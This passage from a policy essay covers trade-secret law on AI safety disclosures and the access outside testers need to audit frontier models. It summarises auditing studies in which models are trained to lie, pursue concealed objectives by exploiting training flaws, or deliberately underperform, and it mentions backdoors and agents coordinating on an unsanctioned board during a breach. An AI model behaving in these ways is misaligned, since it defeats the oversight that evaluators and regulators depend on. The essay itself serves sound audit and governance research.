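| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA could publish most health and safety data | No |

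Between 1972 and 1978, the government explicitly promised secrecy, and Monsanto was entitled to rely on that promise. After the 1978 amendment, the company knew that the EPA might publish its data and chose to submit them anyway in return for a registration. For data submitted before 1972, the majority reasoned that a company in a heavily regulated industry should have foreseen that the government might want to publish. O'Connor disagreed because the Trade Secrets Act already threatened officials with prosecution for disclosing trade secrets. She saw no reason why a promise of secrecy should count only if it appeared in the pesticide law.

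Even for the 1972–78 data, Monsanto could not stop publication. The U.S. Supreme Court found "no constitutional infirmity" in the law and vacated the lower court's order blocking it, although Hattingh writes that the Court struck down part of the law. Publication served a public use, so the company's remedy was to sue the government for money afterwards. That may not reassure an agency with a limited budget, which could owe an enormous sum if it published a training method that had given a leading AI developer a year's head start.

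The same reasoning applies to voluntary testing. The June 2026 executive order offers developers terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property, much as the 1972 law did for pesticide makers. Congress could later allow publication of new submissions, but if the government published secrets that an agency had already accepted under a promise of confidentiality, it might have to compensate the developers.

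### Philip Morris and the effect of early laws

In the tobacco case, the state had not promised confidentiality. In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring manufacturers to list the additives in each brand in order of quantity. The state could publish a list if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that this "could reduce risks to public health". The companies sued before submitting any lists, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, blocked the requirement.

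Judge Juan Torruella, who wrote the lead opinion, looked to legal tradition to judge whether the companies could reasonably expect secrecy. The federal government collected only a combined ingredient list that did not identify brands. Texas collected lists for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential, and Minnesota published only the use of certain harmful substances. Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets. Torruella concluded that the companies had at least some reasonable expectation of secrecy, although no official had assured them of it.

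Torruella then weighed the companies' loss against the public benefit. Publication would make it much easier to copy the formulas of brands worth billions of dollars, and showing that it "could" benefit the public was too weak a standard to justify that. He left room for laws with stricter tests, and did not want to cast doubt on the federal chemicals law, which provides for disclosure when it is necessary to protect health or the environment from an unreasonable risk.

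Massachusetts also argued that the companies had a choice, since they could stop selling there. Torruella answered that Monsanto had received a real benefit in exchange for its data, including a registration and a period of exclusive use, while permission to sell a legal product was not a benefit of that kind. This reasoning could cause trouble for AI laws, because a state that requires every developer to publish a safety report and offers nothing in return looks more like Massachusetts than like the EPA. Hattingh suggests that states could offer a benefit, such as protection from certain lawsuits, to developers that agree to disclose.

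The decision is weaker authority than Monsanto because only two of the three judges agreed on the result, and those two read Monsanto differently. But if courts look to legal tradition to decide what a company may expect, the first AI laws will matter long after legislators amend them. Suppose a state lets developers redact any trade secret for ten years and then orders them to publish some of those secrets. The developers can cite the ten years as evidence that they reasonably expected secrecy. Their evidence would be much weaker if the state had reserved the power to publish from the start, even if it seldom used that power.

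Oregon requires drug companies to report information about prices and lets the state publish trade secrets when the public interest requires it. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit rejected the industry's claim that the law was a taking on its face. Judge Carlos Bea dissented on free speech but agreed with the majority on the taking claim. He reasoned that Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so nobody could reasonably expect absolute protection. The Ninth Circuit also hears federal appeals from California, where several of the leading AI developers are based.

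Oregon had never used its exception, so a company could still bring a stronger claim if the state published a particular secret. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, has petitioned the Supreme Court to hear the case. It argues that under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning a manufacturer could never bring a takings claim over its trade secrets (PhRMA, 2026).

### What developers may redact

According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 lets a developer redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the full text for five years but does not have to send it to anyone. The statute has no procedure for contesting a redaction, so an official who doubted one would probably have to sue.

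In September 2025, Hattingh compared the California bill with drafts from New York, Michigan and Illinois. The other three let the attorney general request the unredacted text, but did not require a request or specify what the attorney general could do with the text. The Michigan and Illinois drafts also had auditors check whether redactions followed the rules. Hattingh doubts that these checks would settle a disputed claim, because the developer chooses the auditor, and the auditor has a much broader job and may have little interest or expertise in trade secret law.

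The FRONTIER Act gives officials more access than California's law does. A developer that redacts a public report must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, though a separate clause on the annual audit entitles officials only to the redacted version. The Act also allows redaction on wider grounds than California's law, including for the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". A developer could argue that this term covers much of what a safety report is supposed to describe.

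The bill lets the Under Secretary, the US attorney general or a participating state attorney general request a review of any redaction in an IVO's assessment report that they consider too broad. The Under Secretary then has 30 days to decide whether the redaction complies with the bill, and may read the full report in private. Members of the public cannot request a review. The procedure does not apply to transparency reports or safety frameworks, so it would cover only the very large developers that must hire an IVO.

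### Hattingh's objections and remedies

Hattingh mainly objects that a developer may lawfully redact a genuine trade secret, however important it is to safety. Hattingh also objects that a developer can redact facts by claiming they are trade secrets when they may not be, and that nobody checks the claim unless the law assigns someone to do it.

The FRONTIER Act's review would help with false claims of secrecy but not genuine ones. The test is whether a redaction is reasonably necessary to protect a trade secret or another listed interest. If it is, the passage stays hidden, even if the public can't understand the model's risks without it.

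Hattingh proposes a public-interest exception that would prevent a developer from using trade secrecy to withhold information needed to "reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact that information on security grounds, and a legislature could explicitly exempt model weights. Other laws already contain similar limits. California's Public Resources Code denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and Pennsylvania can require disclosure of safety information about storage tanks even if it is a trade secret.

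The exception would do little if developers alone decided when it applied, so Hattingh also proposes a review. The developer submits its redactions and reasons to the attorney general, who checks them against the legal standard. If the attorney general objects, the developer gets a hearing and can suggest another way to inform the public. The developer then releases the revised document. A legislature could make the review mandatory or optional, decide who bears the burden of proof, and assign the review to an independent body instead.

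The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 requires a company that wants to hide the identity of a hazardous chemical to justify its trade secret claim to the EPA. The company must show that it has kept the identity secret, that no other law requires disclosure, that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, and that rivals could not easily discover the chemical by reverse engineering. Anyone can petition the EPA to review the claim, and the agency can fine a company for a frivolous one.

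The Toxic Substances Control Act, as amended in 2016, requires the EPA to review nearly all claims that hide a chemical's identity and at least a quarter of the other claims that companies have to substantiate. Protection normally lasts ten years, after which the company must justify it again. Sampling makes sense for an agency with thousands of filings, but frontier developers publish far fewer documents, so an AI regulator could probably read every redaction. It would also need staff who understand model testing, because the claims would be less uniform than those about a chemical's name.

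### A redacted test method

Suppose that Hattingh's developer, which has a secret and very efficient testing procedure, uses it to test for biological risk. (The remaining details are invented.) A full trial, in which novices attempt laboratory tasks with the model's help, takes three months. The developer has found 50 short questions that usually predict the trial's result, and it can run them in an afternoon. In its public safety framework, it states only that it uses a proprietary method and that its latest model scored below the danger threshold. Under SB 53, it would probably not have to disclose anything more about the test.

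Under Hattingh's procedure, the developer would send the attorney general the full passage and justify redacting it on the grounds that few employees know the method, it saves months on every model, and a rival could rebuild it from a one-sentence description. The attorney general's technical staff accept that the method is a trade secret, but find two facts in the redacted text that readers need to judge the result. When the developer compared its short test with full trials of ten earlier models, the short test wrongly cleared two of them. The developer had also run it with the model's safeguards switched on, so a low score might reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability.

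At the hearing, the developer offers to publish those two facts but keep the questions and its method of choosing them secret. The attorney general agrees, and the developer releases a revised framework. Readers can now tell that passing this test is weak evidence of safety, without competitors learning more than that somebody has found a faster test.

A compromise would be harder to find if the weakness lay in the secret itself. For example, the shortcut might be to ask the model to rate its own ability. Readers would need to know this, because a model can underrate itself, but disclosing it would reveal the method. Hattingh's exception would require publication, so the developer would lose its secret. The developer might then bring a takings claim, which would be weaker if the exception had been in the law before it developed the method.

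The procedure also takes time. A framework that changes once a year can wait for a hearing. A transparency report that comes out on launch day can't, unless the law makes the developer file it some weeks earlier or allows a corrected version afterwards. (When an outside evaluator writes the report, the parties usually settle redactions by contract instead.)

### The case for strong protection

Developers argue that forced publication would discourage the work that makes better models. In December 2025, xAI sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). In a later motion, it argued that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data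 and that the law would "gut the AI industry" (Bloomberg Law, *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing*, 2026).

That prediction looks exaggerated for a law that requires only a summary. LawAI, a research institute, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have already published theirs. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that the ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

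The developers argue more convincingly that a later review can correct a wrongly accepted redaction, but publication is permanent. Any harm from publication also falls entirely on the developer, not on the official who orders it. And developers who expect to lose such disputes can describe less in their frameworks, since the laws give them considerable freedom over the contents.

Developers can also argue that the public gains little from the full text if a competent regulator has read it. Judge Torruella made a similar point about tobacco, noting that the companies had complied with confidential filing in Texas and that Massachusetts had not shown that such a system would fail to protect health. The trial judge in Monsanto's case thought that EPA registration and an accurate label told the public enough. The Supreme Court left the choice about disclosure to Congress, but observed that publication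 lets outsiders check the agency's decisions.

For AI, this argument works only if officials have the full text and know how to evaluate it. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department most of the redacted material. Under SB 53, the developer keeps that material, so redacting a test method to hide it from rivals normally hides it from the state too.

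## How much access a safety test needs

The EU's AI Act requires officials to request only the data they strictly need. Following that rule, or writing a similar one into an American bill, requires working out which secrets a safety test uses. Lawmakers' guesses have so far ranged from full model weights in Senator Warner's bill to no outside access in California's SB 53. Researchers have debated the right amount since at least 2024, and a few have now measured what testers gain from extra access.

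### From prompts to weights

Charnock and colleagues separate three things that a developer can grant in different amounts: what testers can do with the model, what they learn about it, and how long they have to test it. They sort what testers can do into three levels.

| Level | What testers can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read replies. In fuller versions, also read the raw reasoning, switch off the filters, and try helpful-only versions and earlier snapshots from training |
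| Grey-box | See output probabilities, some internal activations and the classifiers' responses, and fine-tune the model on their own data |
| White-box | Read and alter all activations, compute gradients, fine-tune with a training objective of their own, and test the classifiers separately |

Activations are the numbers that pass between a model's layers as it processes text. Gradients show how a small change in the input or weights would change the output. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further, usually on a small set of examples.

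In a hypothetical example, a regulator treats a score of 60% on a virology exam as dangerous. The ordinary product scores 20% because it refuses most of the questions. A helpful-only version scores 48%. Its raw reasoning shows that it often finds the right answer but gets the required format wrong, and when the testers fix their instructions, the score rises to 55%. They then fine-tune it on a few dozen worked answers, and it reaches 66%. The testers have used black-box access and one item from the grey-box list, without holding the weights or learning how the developer trained the model.

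A developer could fairly object that the fine-tuning added some virology knowledge to the model instead of revealing what was already there. That objection matters less if the developer sells fine-tuning to customers or if thieves might take the weights, because a criminal could then fine-tune the model to reach 66% too.

Testers need far fewer samples when they can see a model's output probabilities. Suppose a model gives a particular three-word reply to one prompt once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only collect replies needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once, since 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.95. A tester who can see the probabilities can feed in the reply and multiply the probabilities of its words, say 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, to get 0.0001 in a single run. This works only for wordings the tester has thought of.

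The weights themselves come at the far end of the scale, but white-box testing doesn't require the tester to possess them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any process they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. Every test of the model on their list is possible this way. The only thing that requires unrestricted access is copying the model. (Whether anyone can build an interface that is both that flexible and secure is a separate problem.)

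Along with the model, a developer can give testers as little as its standing instructions and a list of the hazardous topics in its training data, or as much as the developer's full test reports and data pipeline. Testers need time to use this information. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week.

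They bundle these choices into three packages. Black-box access with basic information suits a minor update. Grey-box access with more detail suits a model significantly more capable than the last one. White-box access with comprehensive information suits a very large jump in capability, or a release decision that depends on the test. They think developers could offer the grey-box package today. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

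### The argument over black-box testing

In 2021 Google lobbied the EU over its draft AI Act, arguing that there would always be better ways, such as input/output auditing, to check an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and their paper is the usual starting point for the case against it.

Critics of black-box testing argue that a model accepts far too many possible prompts to try them all, so testers have to guess which ones matter. Testers can find failures but can't show that there are none. They are especially likely to miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears. They also learn little about causes. If a system blocks a request, they may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, though this is much less of a problem when the developer lets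 them turn the filters off.

A white-box tester can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards a forbidden answer, which removes much of the guesswork from finding failures. The tester can also attack the activations directly, where some failures are easier to find. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using these methods on an open model, whose internals anyone can inspect, and then trying the attacks on the closed models. This slightly weakens the case for requiring white-box access, because black-box testers can borrow attacks developed on other models.

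Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester could only collect replies and look for slant. A white-box tester could also check whether the model's activations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, the model probably can't be tailoring its replies. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading activations are imperfect, so the example is a reason to want this access, but the test itself is unproven.

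To answer some questions, the tester needs documents or data instead of the model. Researchers who examined widely used open training datasets found that they contained child-abuse-related material others had overlooked. It would have been very hard to establish this by prompting a model.

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call black-box access the minimum for an informative audit because it gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. They also point out that it carries fewer risks than deeper access, but they leave open when an auditor needs more. Both they and Casper and colleagues would accept that black-box tests are useful and that deeper access can reveal more. Neither paper measures how much more, which a legislator weighing trade secrets against safety would want to know.

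### Three auditing tasks, measured

Cen went on to work on such a measure with Goyal and colleagues. Their study, from November 2026, replaces the human auditor with a "probe", a small neural network trained to do the auditor's job. They then vary three resources:

- access, starting with the model's output alone, then adding its raw scores, then its internal layers one by one from the output inwards
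- data, meaning the number of queries the auditor can put to the model
- compute, meaning the size of the probe

They train and score the probe 64 times at each combination of access and data, with different random starting points, and then draw curves through the combinations that score equally well. If a curve connects high access and little data to low access and plenty of data, an auditor could make up for less access with more data, or the reverse. A better probe might score higher with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

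The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. Larger probes made estimates more accurate by 0.02 to 0.10, and increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 improved accuracy by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Access to the model's internals improved accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.03.

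An auditor can estimate the gap in a model's approval rates between two groups from its outputs alone, given enough of them. If a lender's model approves 70% of one group and 55% of another, the gap is 0.15. An auditor who looks at two applicants from each group will typically be wrong by almost 0.5, which makes the estimate useless. With fifty from each group, the typical error falls to about 0.1.

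Detecting falsified responses was a very different task. A dishonest developer falsifies a response by running the model on an input other than the one queried and reporting that result as the answer. Goyal and colleagues made the fraud hard to spot by choosing a similar input that led the model to the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest response. A score of 0.50 is no better than guessing, and 1.00 is perfect.

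When the probe saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the probe's size or the number of queries. A yes-or-no prediction does not reveal the input that produced it. Adding the raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, adding the last internal layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input raised it by another 0.05, to only about 0.69. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

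The third task used real language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, all with public weights. Each had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. These are the average AUROC scores:

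| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts detects lies slightly better than an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no internal access. Combining internal access with 3,000 transcripts works better still. A detector that scores 0.92 ranks a lie below an honest reply 8 times in 100, compared with twice in 100 for a detector that scores 0.98. Nearly all of the benefit of internal access came from the layer closest to the output, and each layer farther from the output added 0.01 or less to the score. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

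The averages hide large differences between models. The probes scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral when they used only the text of the reply. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and where extra data could make up for missing layers. A regulator that based its access rule on tests of Gemma would require too little access to Mistral.

These scores all come from testing the probes on the kind of lie they were trained on. Goyal and colleagues also tested them on unfamiliar kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something after the user states a harmful purpose. For probes with full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure changes its usual answer, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more examples of the familiar lies tended to lower scores slightly,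 and for some kinds of lie, more access also lowered them. The probes may have learned to recognise when a model has been told to deceive, rather than deception itself.

For pre-release testing, 0.67 is probably the more relevant figure. Nobody can give an auditor thousands of labelled lies from a new model whose honesty is still in question, and if the model does lie, it may do so in a way nobody has catalogued.

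### Looking for a hidden goal

An auditor may also have to find a problem that nobody has described. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team plants a flaw in a model and other teams try to find it without being told what it is.

In the best-known auditing game, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its training scored it, and to conceal that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model through an interface failed.

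This is striking evidence for deeper access, but it comes from one model and four teams. It also combines access to two secrets, the weights and the training data. The teams may have found the objective through the training data, in which case the developer could have withheld its weights, or through the activations, in which case it could have withheld its data. A legislator can't tell from this result alone which to demand.

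*AuditBench* provides a much larger comparison, and its results are less favourable to white-box methods. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country's interests or a habit of inventing citations. In place of human teams, they used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and use one extra tool at a time before making ten guesses. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which raised that to 58.0%, was a black-box one in which a helper model wrote many varied openings and the target continued them as plain text. The next two best tools were also black-box.

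White-box tools raised the success rate on the easier models from about 40% to 47%, but on the harder ones they did slightly worse than chat alone. The agent often had useful evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion from it. In one case, a tool that reads activations showed features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles.

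A more skilled investigator might have made better use of the same tool, so these scores depend as much on the agent's skill as on its access. Still, a government office gains little from a legal right to see activations if nobody there can interpret them. The successful black-box tools also needed access that a customer's chat window doesn't provide. They had to write the start of the model's reply or feed it raw text outside the usual chat format. A developer can allow both without revealing anything about the model's internals.

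No tool beat plain chat by more than about two percentage points on the hardest group of models. Current methods may be unable to detect some hidden behaviours, whatever access the law provides.

Permission to fine-tune helped testers more in a game that UK AISI ran with partners. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming. They classified one of the five correctly using prompts and readings of the activations, and two once they could also fine-tune. Both scores are poor, but fine-tuning did bring out the full ability of the underperforming models. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an improvement was only weak evidence that a model had hidden something. Fine-tuning is still useful to a regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because measuring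 the model's ability matters more for that purpose than proving the model hid it.

### Can more data stand in for access?

Goyal and colleagues conclude that access, data and compute can be "fungible", meaning that an auditor can sometimes swap one for another. They think this leaves room for negotiation, since a company that refuses access to its model's internals might offer more queries instead. Charnock and colleagues had earlier written that the different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", because some flaws, such as backdoors, are very hard to find from outside, even for a tester with the full training data.

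Calling data and internal access "fungible" overstates what the measurements show. In the fairness task, internal access added almost nothing, so there was little for more data to replace. In the falsification task, an auditor who saw only predictions scored 0.50 regardless of the amount of data. Lie detection was the only task where more data partly made up for missing access, and even there thirty times the data did not quite replace one internal layer, except with Mistral. *AuditBench* provides better evidence that one can replace the other, because extensive automated prompting beat internal access there.

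Charnock and colleagues also suggest that a developer who can't give testers more time could partly make up for this by sharing output probabilities. That seems to work for estimating how often something happens, but not for searching for something unknown.

These results are too limited to justify a legal standard yet. The classifiers in the first two tasks took five inputs and had three small internal layers, so they bear little resemblance to a frontier model. The only task with language models used benchmark questions and one kind of lie for training. The published curves also show the best of each 64 runs, which overstates how well the probes usually perform. None of the three tasks measured a dangerous capability, which is the main thing governments want to test before release.

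When Goyal and colleagues found that compute adds little, they counted only the size of the auditor's probe, which had at most 30,000 parameters in the lie-detection task. A tester who runs a frontier model through long cyberattack exercises needs compute mostly to run the model itself, so a tight limit on compute would badly weaken the test.

The method does carry over. A body such as CAISI could run the same kind of comparison on open-weight models, using the tests it intends to apply, before deciding what to demand from developers of closed ones.

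### What a statute could specify

Brundage and colleagues recommend that access be proportional to an audit's scope and to the confidence people want to place in it. For a statute, this means tying access to the purpose of the test. The following is one way to do that on present evidence.

| Purpose of the test | What the developer must provide | What it can normally keep |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how often a model shows a known behaviour | The model as sold, a large number of queries, output probabilities if the behaviour is rare | Internals, training data |
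| Measuring a dangerous capability | A helpful-only version, raw reasoning, the ability to switch filters off, the developer's own test results; fine-tuning if the score is near the danger threshold | Weights, details of the training method |
| Testing safeguards | The full system as sold, each filter separately, classifier scores, known weaknesses | Weights, most training data |
| Checking whether reported results are genuine | Raw scores and activations from runs that the tester controls, full test transcripts | A copy of the weights |
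| Looking for hidden goals | Activations, fine-tuning, relevant training records, logs of internal use | Records unrelated to the model's behaviour |

The last row requires the most access because much of the evidence lies outside the model. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims a developer should be able to make about whether its model would try to subvert the controls on it: training did not reward subversion, strong tests found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it during internal use, and the model's reasoning would reveal any attempt. Prompting a finished model mainly tests the second claim. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires the company's internal logs.

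Timing matters for the same reason. Apollo argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest here because it offers this kind of evaluation. In November it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to examine all four areas. So at least one developer now accepts roughly the access in the bottom row, on terms it helped to set.

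None of the rows requires the government to take a copy of the weights, so Warner's bill is hard to justify by the strength of the tests alone. Secrecy might still justify it, because the developer can't see the test questions if the NSA runs the model on its own classified machines. Secure enclaves and similar tools may eventually keep the questions secret without requiring the developer to hand over the weights.

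The duty to give testers access needs careful wording because developers could exploit inconsistent definitions. Two of the leading papers differ on ordinary fine-tuning, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access and Casper and colleagues as white-box. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers adopt shared definitions of black-, grey- and white-box access. A rule that names the ability ("the tester may fine-tune the model on data of its choice") would leave less room for dispute. Lists of such abilities go out of date quickly, so a legislature could put the purposes of access in the statute and let an agency maintain the list.

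The law could also let testers start with less access and request more when they have a reason, such as a score just under the threshold or an unexplained gap between their results and the developer's. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose a useful default: evaluators working inside a company get any further information they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. In a mandatory regime, an official would need the power to overrule a bad reason within days, because the release date is usually close.

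The statute should also set a minimum test period. If the 21 days in Warner's bill are calendar days, they come to about 15 working days, a week short of the EU code's benchmark. Even the code's period would be tight for a tester who began with prompts, found something odd in the second week and only then received permission to fine-tune.

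## Outside evaluators and the fight over what they may publish

The public can't read a developer's training records and internal logs, so it relies on what outside evaluators are free to report. A contract that protects the developer's secrets can easily protect it from criticism too. During 2026, leading developers gave private evaluators much deeper access than before, and much of the argument shifted from what evaluators could see to what they could publish.

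### How an evaluator keeps secrets

METR (2026) outlines its own precautions. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer gives it an unreleased model, staff refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers on that evaluation can read what the model writes. New staff rehearse their answers to awkward questions. The policy also covers less obvious leaks. A meeting title on a room display can reveal a client, and a researcher who denies having access to one company's model helps listeners guess which company's model the researcher does have.

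Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because evaluators are still a target. In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained anything sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

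Developers can add controls of their own, and each one costs the evaluator some independence.

| Control | Leak it prevents | Cost to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality contract | Staff revealing secrets in conversation, in print or in a later job | The evaluator can't correct a misleading company statement if the proof is confidential |
| Work on company premises | Copying of files, and theft from the evaluator's own systems | The company can track what the evaluator reads, and can end access at any time |
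| Company staff as observers | Evaluators reading or copying things outside their remit | The company learns the test questions early, and employees may speak less freely |
| Ban on working for two developers at once | Know-how passing from one developer to another | The evaluator depends on a single client and can't compare companies |
| Company review before publication | Secrets appearing in print | The company can cut findings that embarrass it |

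Confidentiality rules limit what the best-informed outsiders can say. METR tells its staff to base comments about developers only on public information and to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to a given ability. If a company makes a misleading claim of that kind, METR's staff can't use what they know confidentially to contradict it.

Working on company premises lowers the risk of theft because the evaluator never holds a copy of the proprietary data. But company computers can record every file an evaluator opens, so managers may learn which problem the evaluator is pursuing before the evaluator has enough evidence to report it. A contract could make this less likely by letting only the company's security staff read those records.

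A ban on working for two developers could apply to individuals or to whole organisations. A large evaluator could comply with a ban on individuals by keeping two separate teams, and would lose little. A ban on organisations would rule out projects such as the pilot study in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Neither version would stop someone from leaving one developer and starting at its rival a month later, so a cooling-off period would still be needed.

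Review before publication can range from correcting factual errors to vetoing the whole report. In the four-company pilot, METR gave each company a private report on its own models. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which collects METR's posts, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. METR said no company had redacted anything important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

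The pilot's withdrawal rule would not suit a mandatory regime. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the exercise, states that any company could have withdrawn at any point and that METR would then have treated it as never having taken part. This may have helped METR recruit four rivals, but it also means that a company with alarming results could have withdrawn without readers of the report knowing.

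### What an auditor can conclude

"Independently audited" can mean that the auditor spent a week using a chat window or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits, with higher levels requiring the auditor to take less on trust.

Suppose a developer claims its new model gives no meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon, and an auditor finds nothing to contradict this. At AAL-1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and draws conclusions mainly about one system. The auditor could conclude that the model it received gave no such help in its tests, but that conclusion assumes the company supplied the right model and described it accurately.

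At AAL-2, the auditor would see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. It could also say whether internal records support the claim and whether employees use a less restricted version of the model. At AAL-3, the auditor would rely on still fewer of the company's assurances, so its conclusion should hold even if some of them were wrong. At AAL-4, it could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important.

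Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. But they concede, against that interest, that the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So a law that requires audits today can give the public better-informed judgements about a developer, but the auditor can't guarantee that a determined developer hasn't lied.

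A statute could require every audit report to state its level and the assumptions behind it. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. An audit done in March, for example, would expire if the developer retrained the model in April.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much a company can limit an evaluator's work before it redacts anything. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three researchers as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days under the terms Goyal and colleagues describe, which included seven agreed questions and a ban on querying the main model.

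noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they did the work without payment, and that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. The researchers had at most 18 working days between them. To read every message, each would have needed to get through almost 4,000 a day.

OpenAI also limited the period the researchers could examine. Fortune (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, while Redwood Research's copy of the report lists 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the researchers did not examine how OpenAI responded after the attack. OpenAI described its response in its own 37-page account, published the same day.

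METR wants much more than this for a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder, METR says outsiders should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, someone would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. The Decoder notes that a narrower first investigation gives the public the basic facts sooner. METR and Redwood published 91 pages about six weeks after the attack ended.

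OpenAI could also redact the report, but according to the report, except where noted, it removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. Limiting the report to seven questions therefore seems to have kept more from the public than the redactions did. A rule that protected only the evaluator's right to publish would have changed little here, because the company had already agreed which questions the report would answer. The investigation was probably AAL-1 at best on the scale of assurance levels.

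No law required OpenAI to give outside investigators access, because the breach fell outside California's definition of a reportable incident. If the researchers had refused the terms, there might have been no outside investigation.

### Promises and contract terms

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI made broader promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Both companies also offered embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff.

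The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and an institute founded by Miles Brundage, replied with an open letter on 18 September. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among dozens of signatories. The letter asked for:

- the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own risk assessors
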